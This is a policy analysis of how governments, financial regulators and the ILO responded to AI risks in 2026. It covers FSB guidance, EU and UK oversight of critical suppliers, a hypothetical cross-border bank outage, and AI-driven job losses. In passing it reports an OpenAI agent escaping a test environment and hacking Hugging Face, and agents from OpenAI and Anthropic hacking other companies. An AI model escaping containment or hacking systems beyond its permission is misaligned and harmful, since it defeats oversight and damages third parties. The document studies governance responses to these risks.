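A government may act differently after a crash than its earlier views suggest. George W. Bush's administration had generally favoured light regulation, yet in November 2008 Bush hosted the first G20 leaders' summit. The aims of the 2026 presidency help explain why that year's agreements were weak, but they are less useful for predicting what would follow a banking collapse.

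### Mythos and the financial authorities

In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with advanced coding and cybersecurity abilities. It withheld the model from the public because of the risks, according to Euronews (2026). A model that finds flaws in banking software can help a bank repair them or an attacker exploit them, so it matters who gets access first.

Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported that the US government controlled the rollout tightly and at one point allowed only US nationals to use the model. That may have kept the model from some attackers, but it would also have excluded foreign staff at banks whose software contained the same flaws. Washington acted much as Simmons would expect of a dominant power, except that other governments could not copy its decision because they had no comparable control over Anthropic.

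Finance ministries and central banks discussed the problem when the FSB's members met in London on 1 June, but the meeting produced only a shared warning and no new duties. According to the FSB (2026), members were particularly concerned that simultaneous shocks could expose several weaknesses in the financial system. Its statement also said that powerful new models could sharply increase the risk of cyberattacks, 日本時事新聞 reports. Banks needed to install security updates quickly, but a rushed or badly handled update could itself spread disruption.

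Nine days later the FSB published its draft sound practices on AI. The US presidency had asked for them, and the FSB's members worked on an "accelerated timeframe", according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). The practices are addressed to banks, insurers and other financial firms, whereas a Basel standard is addressed to the authorities that regulate such firms. The FSB called them a "menu" that a firm could choose from based on its size and the importance of the task it gave to AI. One of the practices is to include AI in cyberattack exercises.

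The draft was also meant to encourage the use of AI. It warned firms that not adopting AI carries risks too, since a bank without it may find fraud harder to detect. This warning suits a government that wants fewer obstacles to the technology, though it is also reasonable advice. The FSB presented the final version, released on 15 October, as a practical toolkit that it would revise as AI changed. Boards of directors were strongly encouraged to consult it, but no government promised to require them to do so.

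Bailey went further in his 31 August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, who were about to meet in Asheville, North Carolina. Seers recounts that by then an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Bailey warned that AI risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He also wrote that many countries had no procedures for managing the development and release of advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

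Bailey asked governments to support safe model release around the world, and wrote that this "should in my view be a priority". The request covered the companies that build AI as well as the banks that use it, and the FSB has little authority in this area. The FSB (2026) said only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise.

The letter gave the financial sector more specific advice. Bailey asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupted several of them at once and to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no working software. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) compares this with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register, where an attack overwrites data across the financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account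 balances might rush to withdraw their money.

Such an attack could meet most of the conditions for cooperation, because banks everywhere use similar software and no country could be sure of escaping. But it might split the powers if investigators blamed one of them. In 2026 governments had only the warning of an attack, and they responded by issuing advice.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

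In September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is the closest thing in the 2026 record to the duties to warn other countries that states accepted after Chernobyl, but a government that failed to report an AI incident would not be breaking a treaty.

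Supporters of binding rules could still hope the channel will prepare the way for a treaty, as non-binding guidelines issued before Chernobyl did. If American and Chinese officials learn to use the channel in calm times, a crash might persuade them to make reporting compulsory. To help in finance, the channel would have to cover failures at banks and exchanges, and the officials answering it would need to know whom to call there.

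On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name is less significant than it sounds, because an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence" without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

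An auditor could find a weakness that would otherwise have helped cause a crash, and the deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments. But the accord is between one government and companies, so it is not even soft law between states. Congress could turn the commitments into domestic law after a crash without consulting China.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military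 SI*, no written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement.

Leaders sometimes agree on a principle first and leave officials to write the text. The principle here concerned human control, especially in war, and neither leader's reported remarks mentioned banks or markets. A safeguard against AI systems starting a war would not necessarily limit how they sell shares.

### The fall in AI shares

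A fall in technology shares that autumn was another modest test. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US index, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to doubts about how AI companies would finance their spending and what they would earn from it. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

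These worries were about money invested in AI rather than the behaviour of AI systems, so a joint rule on trading agents would not have addressed them. The fall was also much smaller than the crashes of 1987 and 2020.

The FSB's members met in Basel eleven days after the sell-off. They were worried about whether AI borrowers could repay their debts, whereas a year earlier they had worried mainly about the price of AI shares. They agreed that advanced models had increased the risks to the financial system, but judged the system still resilient. They discussed more work on AI and fraud, on keeping services running, and on whether to update the FSB's existing AI documents. During the meetings Liao and Bailey discussed global financial stability, so China was talking to the FSB at a senior level.

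The 2027 work plan is due early that year, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. AI is among its priorities, along with stablecoins, non-bank finance and cross-border payments. In the week of the meeting, Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported that policymakers at the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve had also warned of an AI bubble. Share prices remained weak, and on 4 December the Nasdaq closed slightly below its 5 November level, according to Xinhua.

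### Soft law as the limit

None of the year's main responses created a legal duty between states.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Who took part | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Restricted access to Mythos | US government and Anthropic | National control |
| June and October | Sound practices on AI | FSB members | Non-binding advice to firms |
| August | Call for safe model release | FSB chair | Request to governments |
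| September | AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Political arrangement |
| September | White House Accord | US government and AI companies | Voluntary commitments |
| November | Priorities for 2027 | FSB members | Work plan |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump and Xi | Political statement |

One reading is that soft law is the most these governments will ever accept. Another is that they have not yet suffered enough to accept more. The 2026 record can hardly separate the two, because both predict weak agreements in a year without a severe crash. Suppose someone considers the two readings equally likely at first. If soft law is the limit, a year of soft law is certain. If governments are waiting for a large shock, such a year is still very likely, say 90 per cent. The probability of the first reading then rises only from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent:

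0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

After 2008, governments went as far as soft law allows on bank capital, with a precise standard, a deadline and public grades for each country. In 2026 the FSB's members could have done the same for AI without signing a treaty, but they offered only a menu of options and said they did not intend to set a standard. This suggests that more than a reluctance to sign treaties held them back. They probably wanted little regulation in the first place, though a shock could make them want more.

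A shock could not easily change the rivalry over AI. Bank regulators in 2008 had no comparable rivalry to overcome. With its restrictions on Mythos, the American government has treated a model partly as a national asset, and a crash would not make such an asset less valuable. After seeing AI disable a banking system, a government might want even more to keep the best models under its own control.

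A severe crash that hurt both countries would therefore probably lead them to agree on a financial standard, rather than just advice, for matters such as reporting AI failures and reducing banks' dependence on a few suppliers. Both already sit in the body that would write it, and neither would have to slow its AI companies. A binding agreement to warn each other of AI incidents is also possible, since it would require little of either and they already have a channel for it. A treaty limiting the models would need both governments to fear the technology more than falling behind. Little that either did in 2026 suggests that a financial loss alone would bring that about.

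## Whether rules made after a crash would reach AI developers

Financial regulators can give orders to banks, exchanges and insurers, and in some places they now oversee the technology companies that serve them. They have almost no authority over how a company trains an AI model that it sells to customers of all kinds. After an AI-driven crash, they could therefore impose strict rules on using AI in finance without regulating how AI is built. The FSB's 2026 sound practices similarly advise financial firms rather than developers.

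Financial supervisors already address AI through the banks that use it. In October 2026, US and European regulators were asking banks about their AI agents, their use of Chinese-built models and their plans for recovering from cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*). They can require a bank to answer such questions, but not the Chinese company that built its model.

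### How the EU oversees suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and control their dependence on suppliers. It also lets the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. The first annual report on DORA incidents attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

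The authorities choose suppliers from registers in which every financial firm lists its technology contracts. They ask how much the financial system relies on a supplier, whether firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The supplier can then object before the final decision, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

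In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical third-party providers (CTPPs) under DORA. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecoms and data-centre companies, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. DORA still covers some AI models indirectly, because Google's cloud business sells Google's own models, and Amazon and Microsoft resell models from other developers. If a bank uses an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud, EU overseers can ask Amazon how it keeps the service running, but that power doesn't let them ask Anthropic how it trained the model.

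At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, perhaps because banks prefer suppliers that their supervisors already know. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also describes oversight of AI developers as an extension of the framework for cloud companies. The EU would not need a new law, so a serious AI outage at European banks could lead to designations fairly quickly.

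### What an EU overseer can do

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated company. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes. Under the text in Advisera's *Article 35*, if the company withholds information or refuses an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for no more than six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, would pay at most €1 million a day and roughly €180 million in total, about half of 1 per cent of its annual turnover.

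A supplier that cooperates with an inspection but rejects the recommendations does not face the penalty. It must explain its reasons, and the overseer can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend their use of the service until the supplier deals with the risk, according to Advisera's *Article 42*. They can also make banks end the contract.

That last resort is least credible when banks depend most on the supplier. If forty banks have no substitute for a model that checks their payments, regulators and the supplier both know that suspending it could cause the outage the regulators want to prevent.

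The overseer's power is further weakened because many of the designated companies have their headquarters in the United States. DORA requires a designated foreign company to set up an EU subsidiary within a year if EU financial firms are to keep using it. But the overseer can inspect premises abroad only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Article 44 of DORA (EUR-Lex) allows the EU authorities to make administrative arrangements with foreign supervisors, mainly to develop good practice, but gives them no right to those supervisors' help.

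### Britain's regime

In 2021 the Bank of England concluded that financial firms' growing reliance on a few cloud and other suppliers could threaten stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers directly. Britain then built its own system for doing so, which HM Treasury (2024) traces from that warning to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee them together.

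The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British company. These companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Tech Monitor lists resilience tests and regular self-assessments among their duties. They must also keep regulators and the firms that rely on their services informed during major incidents.

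| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three EU supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| First designations | 19 companies, November 2025 | 4 companies, July 2026 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| Orders to the supplier | Information and inspections; changes only by recommendation | Binding rules and directions |
| Final sanction | Banks must suspend or end their use of the service | Regulators restrict or ban the supplier's services to financial firms |

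British regulators can therefore tell a supplier what to do, which EU overseers cannot. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* limits their oversight to the resilience of services for UK financial firms. The Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, excludes a company's wider operations from that oversight. If the Treasury designated an AI developer, regulators could require it to test an update before sending it to banks, but they could not stop it from training a more powerful model or releasing that model to the public.

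A rule about testing could still affect customers other than British banks, because a developer that has to test updates carefully for those banks may find it cheaper to test every update the same way. That would change how it releases models, though probably not which models it builds.

Designation also helps only when the developer supplies the firms that are harmed. An attacker could break into a bank using an open-weight model whose developer has no contract with any financial firm. If AI companies defaulted on their debts, regulators would focus on the lenders.

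British and EU regulators linked the two regimes in January 2026 by signing a memorandum of understanding on overseeing critical suppliers. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) describes it as an outline deal to reduce the risk from cyberattacks and outages. The memorandum is soft law, but each side has real powers at home to back it up. Both regimes were set up without a financial crash to prompt them.

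### Laws aimed at developers

Other laws govern how AI is built. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. In October 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

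The Act may not treat a banking failure as a serious incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the Act's categories generally require harm to have occurred already. The category for critical infrastructure covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so a morning without card payments would probably not qualify. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It is doubtful whether money lost through delayed payments would count as property damage.

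American developers may also regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the three companies, which first wanted federal oversight, were planning their own standards body. Their model is FINRA, the body through which US brokers police their own industry. FINRA can fine or expel brokers because federal law requires most of them to join, and the SEC supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave. Congress could pass one after a crash, and this domestic law would reach many of the leading developers more directly than any rule for banks.

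### Four proposals that would go further

Several proposals would give governments a way to deal with AI failures together. They differ considerably in ambition.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What they could do | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board | National regulators and standards bodies, working with AI companies | Pool expertise, and prevent or contain AI crises | Left open |
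| FSB crisis arrangements extended to AI | The FSB's members | Share information and coordinate their responses | Non-binding |
| Global register of AI incidents in finance | Financial regulators | Report incidents to a partly public database | A global mandate, of unspecified form |
| Thresholds for escalating incidents | Governments that adopt them | Decide which incidents need an international response | Guidance or a treaty |

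The political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who later joined Microsoft, proposed the Geotechnology Stability Board in a 2023 essay, *The AI Power Paradox*. They took the idea from the FSB and other institutions that watch for threats to the whole financial system. Their board would watch for threats from AI, and would deal directly with technology companies because they control so much of what happens in AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) also lists managing emerging stability risks, as the FSB does, among the functions that AI governance needs. It argues that governments should ask which functions matter rather than look for one institution to copy.

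Most FSB members can impose an agreed standard on their own banks, but few governments have an agency with similar powers over AI developers, which weakens the comparison with the FSB. A board of officials without such powers at home would have little to coordinate, and the companies taking part would know far more than the officials. Governments would probably have to set up national agencies first.

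Chatham House suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to AI, which would be easier because the FSB already exists. One model could be the crisis management groups for the largest international banks, in which regulators from a bank's home country and its main foreign markets plan together for its failure. Regulators could form a similar group for an AI supplier that many banks depend on. The FSB has also published a common format for reporting operational incidents, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare.

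The FSB has no authority over AI companies, and Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. It also thinks forums that work by consensus will probably be too slow in an emergency, so it recommends back-channels between governments and domestic emergency powers that take effect when an event meets a condition set in advance. Ministers could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system, subject to court review. Under this plan, the FSB would help governments share information, but each government would still issue its own orders.

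*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global register of AI trading incidents. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on volunteers and news stories, so they miss many trading failures that firms report to regulators in confidence. Only regulators would report to the register. Each entry would have 15 fields, covering the market, trading volume, the effect on prices and the AI system involved. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5 per cent, or if volume differed by more than 20 per cent from its 30-day average.

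The register would omit all dates and times to protect firms' secrets. Gupta and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 invented incidents, modelled partly on real ones, and found that the type of AI system influenced trading behaviour much more than location did. The test shows that regulators could analyse such data, but the pattern may partly reflect how the researchers generated the data.

The register's missing dates are a serious flaw for anyone who wants to understand a crash. If three countries each reported that a model had sold heavily, nobody could tell whether the sales happened on one morning or over two years. The thresholds are also a problem, because a share that normally trades 10 million times a day would cross the volume threshold at 12 million, which can happen on any day with company news. Regulators would have to show that AI was responsible, which is often the hardest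 part.

Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An official first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the rules. Theft of a model's weights, help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a developer's loss of control over its model is escalated immediately, even if no one has been hurt yet. For other incidents, the official looks for earlier cases with the same root cause, rates the harm of the whole group on a five-level scale, and judges whether containing it requires other countries' help. An incident at level 4 or 5 that requires their help is escalated. A less severe cross-border case, or a revealing near miss, leads only to an alert.

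In a test on ten real incidents, the procedure led to escalation in five, an alert in two and no international response in three. None of the ten was a failure at a bank or in a market. The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was clear, and worst for small harms that built up across millions of users.

A procedure of this kind could become binding. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations already oblige states to report certain diseases, such as smallpox, from the first case. But reporting an AI incident could mean accusing one of a government's own companies, which reporting smallpox usually does not. States would first have to establish whether AI caused the incident, and the developer's home government might have both the best evidence and a good reason to say it didn't. Another problem, Gomez and colleagues find, is that a developer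 may see its model misbehave without seeing any of the damage that follows.

### One model, three banks

Suppose an American developer supplies a model that checks payments for fraud to banks in Frankfurt, London and New York. Neither the EU nor Britain has designated the developer. At 7 a.m. in Frankfurt (6 a.m. in London and 1 a.m. in New York), the developer sends an update that makes the model reject valid payments. By mid-morning in Europe, 150,000 customers of each European bank cannot pay for anything, and the New York bank has a growing queue of blocked transfers.

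The Frankfurt bank has the strictest deadline. The failure affects more than 100,000 clients and costs more than €100,000, which are two of the DORA thresholds that Gomez and colleagues list. The bank must report within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. The German regulator passes the report to the EU authorities. The London bank must promptly tell the PRA and the FCA. The New York bank has 36 hours after it decides the incident is serious enough to report, under a rule that US banking agencies adopted in 2021.

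Neither DORA nor the British regime requires the developer to report to a financial regulator. The developer may have to warn its American bank customers if the disruption lasts four hours. No financial regulator has to tell its counterparts across the Atlantic, and the British-EU memorandum is about designated suppliers. Officials in the three countries know one another and might talk by lunchtime, but until then each sees only a payments problem at a local bank.

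Each regulator can order its own bank to switch the model off, use a backup or check payments by hand. None of the three can use these powers to make the developer restore the old version for everyone. The developer would almost certainly do that anyway once its customers complained, and in a simple case the lack of authority might delay the fix by only a few hours.

If the EU and Britain had designated the developer, it would have had to inform the British regulators early, who could have ordered it to restore the old version for British banks. The EU's lead overseer could have demanded the update's test results and recommended better testing. Neither the British regulators nor the overseer could have given orders about the service in New York.

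The proposals would mostly help officials see sooner that the failures are connected. A crisis group under the FSB could require its members to call one another when the same supplier fails in two countries, and might then find the common cause within an hour or two. A Geotechnology Stability Board could bring the developer into that call. Under the escalation procedure, officials would group the three failures because they share a root cause. They would probably issue an alert, since the harm is modest and the developer can end it alone. The global register would not help, because no trade moved a price.

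Cooperation could fail in a harder version of the case. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the old version, so restoring it is unsafe. The only safe replacement is a new model that the US government allows only American customers to use. Washington restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026. British regulators could order a designated developer to keep its service to London running, but the developer could not supply the new model without breaking American law. The FSB could arrange a call, and an escalation procedure could classify the incident as severe, but neither would require the United States to let the developer supply the model.

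The London and Frankfurt banks would then depend on a decision in Washington. Their governments could ask Washington to promise in advance that American developers may keep supplying critical financial services abroad during an emergency. A non-binding promise might be enough between close allies. A government that doubted the promise could ask for a treaty, or tell its banks to keep a second model from another country.

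## What a sudden loss of jobs would bring

Governments can halt a market in seconds and rescue a bank over a weekend, but they can't replace a million jobs that quickly. Labour ministers, trade negotiators and tax authorities would handle the response to a labour shock, instead of financial regulators. Earlier job losses give little reason to expect that binding international rules would be more likely after a labour shock than after a crash, even though the labour ministers' international body, the ILO, already makes treaties.

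### A shock without a date

Investigators timed the flash crash of 2010 to the second, but job losses from AI may have no identifiable start, because employers can cut staff by not replacing people who leave. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, loses 15 per cent of them each year to resignation and retirement, and replaces only a third of those. After two years it has 810 employees and has dismissed nobody. The people harmed are applicants who never get an interview, and they have no redundancy notice to show a reporter or a minister. Such a slow loss is less likely than a crash to open a policy window.

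Gains and losses also fall on different people. When a bank replaces its clerks with AI, its owners and the AI developer gain while the clerks lose. A government can tax the winners to help the losers if they all live in one country, but no single government can do both if the clerks live abroad.

### Young workers in US payroll data

The most detailed recent evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

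| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | About +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses, but employment of young workers in the exposed jobs fell by 11 per cent. If it had kept pace with employment in other jobs, it would have risen by 10 per cent, so it was 19 per cent lower than it would have been. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. It came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

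The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern, so it points towards AI. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, which is the central argument of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal.

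The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. But it describes losses in particular kinds of work. Four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, had earlier found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a US household survey.

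AI may therefore be making it harder to start a career in some occupations, but it has not yet caused a labour shock.

### Call centres and lost exports

Call centres are a useful early case because they sell their services across borders and chatbots can already do part of the work. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after rising in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, only about 11 per cent of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into better-paid work such as technical support or software. Half went to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

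By contrast, Philippine contact-centre and business-process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). South Africa added 26,346 jobs serving foreign customers in the 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018, Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*.

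Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total includes back-office work as well as call centres, and one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. AI may help move work abroad. Fortune (2026) reports research finding that an early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks easier translation may now be doing something similar for labour. The sources have weaknesses. Industry associations want to reassure clients and recruits, while Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which may cover call-centre workers unevenly.

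Outsourcing employment in the Philippines has grown more slowly than the industry once hoped. The original target of 2.5 million workers by 2028 would have required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year. The revised best case is 2.14 million, or roughly 4 per cent a year, close to the 3.7 per cent growth of 2025. Whether AI ends that growth depends partly on demand. In one study, support workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour with AI help. At that rate, 87 people could do the work of 100 if the number of problems stayed the same, but all 100 would still be needed if it rose by 15 per cent.

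Suppose, with invented figures, that an American bank pays a Manila company $20 million a year to handle its customer service. The bank then buys an AI service from a US developer for $3 million and cuts the Manila contract to $10 million.

| Who | Change per year |
|---|---|
| American bank | Saves $7 million |
| US AI developer | Receives $3 million |
| Manila company and its workers | Lose $10 million |

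Before the developer's own costs, the two American companies together gain as much as the Philippines loses in exports. No American has lost a job, so the US government has no unemployment to respond to. The Philippine government has lost tax revenue and cannot tax either company on the gain. Outsourcing earned the Philippines about $40 billion in 2025, equal to roughly 8 per cent of GDP, so a rapid decline would be a serious national problem.

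### Binding labour standards

People who expect binding rules can point to the ILO, which has made labour treaties since 1919. Each member country sends four delegates to its annual conference, two for the government and one each for employers and workers, and each delegate votes separately. A new convention normally goes through two rounds of discussion and needs a two-thirds majority (UN Today's *How are international labour standards born*). Governments must then submit it to their parliaments or another competent authority, normally within twelve months (HRDI's *Conventions and Recommendations*), but they do not have to ratify it.

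A country that ratifies a convention has to make its law comply with it and report to the ILO regularly. Independent experts read the reports and publish their criticisms. The ILO cannot fine anyone, and its strongest power is to recommend that other members act against a government that ignores its findings. It has done this only twice, against Myanmar in 2000 and Belarus in 2023.

The Depression produced conventions that dealt directly with unemployment. A 1934 convention required countries to pay benefits or allowances to people who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own. The Forty-Hour Week Convention followed in 1935. Its preamble mentions millions of unemployed people and says that workers should share the benefits of "rapid technical progress". The convention did not take effect until 1957, and about fifteen countries have ratified it. Two related conventions, on public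 works and textiles, never took effect.

Competition explains much of this. If a country cuts the working week from 48 hours to 40 and keeps weekly pay the same, each hour of labour costs 20 per cent more. Its exporters lose business unless competing countries do the same, so each government waits for the others. France and Italy had openly waited in the 1920s, when they ratified the ILO's 48-hour convention on condition that other industrial countries joined.

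The forty-hour week spread through domestic law anyway. France adopted it in 1936, and in 1938 the United States passed a law that phased in overtime pay after 40 hours. Neither country has ratified the 1935 convention.

The ILO's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982 already covers some job losses from AI, because it applies to dismissals for technological reasons. An employer planning such dismissals must consult workers' representatives and, at least for larger cuts, notify the authorities. About 35 countries have ratified the convention, but the United States, China, Britain and Germany have not. It also covers only dismissals, so it would not help graduates who cannot find a first job.

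### The convention on platform work

The ILO adopted a binding convention on platform work, such as food delivery, taxi driving and online data labelling, on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain abstained. India and Japan also abstained, according to Bot Populi, a website on technology and development.

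This convention, No. 193, is the first ILO treaty with express rights concerning automated systems at work. The labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano, who helped the workers' side in the negotiations, sets out its main rules in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*:

- Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers in advance if automated systems will monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their conditions.
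- Article 14 requires governments to ensure that platforms use such systems responsibly and consistently with fundamental labour rights, such as the right to organise.
- Article 15 lets workers ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them, and for a review if the platform withholds their pay, suspends or deactivates their account, or dismisses them.

Suppose a delivery platform's fraud detector wrongly suspends a courier. In a country that has ratified the convention, the courier could ask why and have the decision reviewed with "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano thinks this must mean a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. Bot Populi warns that a platform could satisfy a narrow reading by having someone approve the result without checking it. If the software only offered the courier fewer deliveries, the courier would have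 a right to an explanation under the convention but might not have a right to a review. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work is stricter because it requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss a worker.

The convention covers only platforms, although ordinary employers also use software to manage people. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 OECD survey in which 90 per cent of US managers worked at firms with at least one such tool. The convention regulates how AI manages workers but does not address whether AI may replace them. A platform that replaced all its data labellers with a model would probably not breach it, provided the dismissals were otherwise lawful.

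The ILO produced this treaty without a labour shock. De Stefano wrote the organisation's first paper on platform work in 2016, the ILO put a possible standard on its agenda in 2023, and negotiators took two conferences to finish it. They ran out of time for the non-binding recommendation that was meant to accompany the treaty and give detailed guidance. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that unions there were still pressing their government to ratify in September. Steady work inside the ILO can therefore lead to binding rules on AI without a crisis, but this took a decade, and the country with many of the leading AI companies voted no.

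### Soft commitments

After 2008 the ILO responded faster and asked less of countries. In June 2009 its conference adopted the Global Jobs Pact, a set of policies countries could choose from, including public works, training, help for small firms, wider social protection, and work-sharing, in which employees work fewer hours so that their employer can keep more of them. G20 leaders welcomed the Pact in Pittsburgh that September, but countries did not have to ratify it.

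It is hard to show that the Pact changed what governments did. About 1.5 million German workers were already on subsidised short hours in May 2009, a month before the conference adopted it. The Pact probably did more to spread and defend such policies than to start them. It also called for basic social protection everywhere, which led to an ILO recommendation in 2012, also non-binding.

COVID-19 destroyed jobs much faster, with the United States losing more than 20 million in April 2020 alone. Governments paid for benefits and furloughs in their own countries, and in June 2021 the ILO's members agreed on a non-binding call to action.

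The EU went further in May 2020, when it adopted a regulation letting it borrow up to €100 billion and lend the money to member states for short-time work and similar schemes. Member states backed the loans with guarantees, so they needed binding law for much the same reason that euro governments had needed a treaty for their rescue fund. A worldwide fund for displaced workers would also need enforceable promises, but it would have no legislature or budget like the EU's to support it.

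### Protection at home

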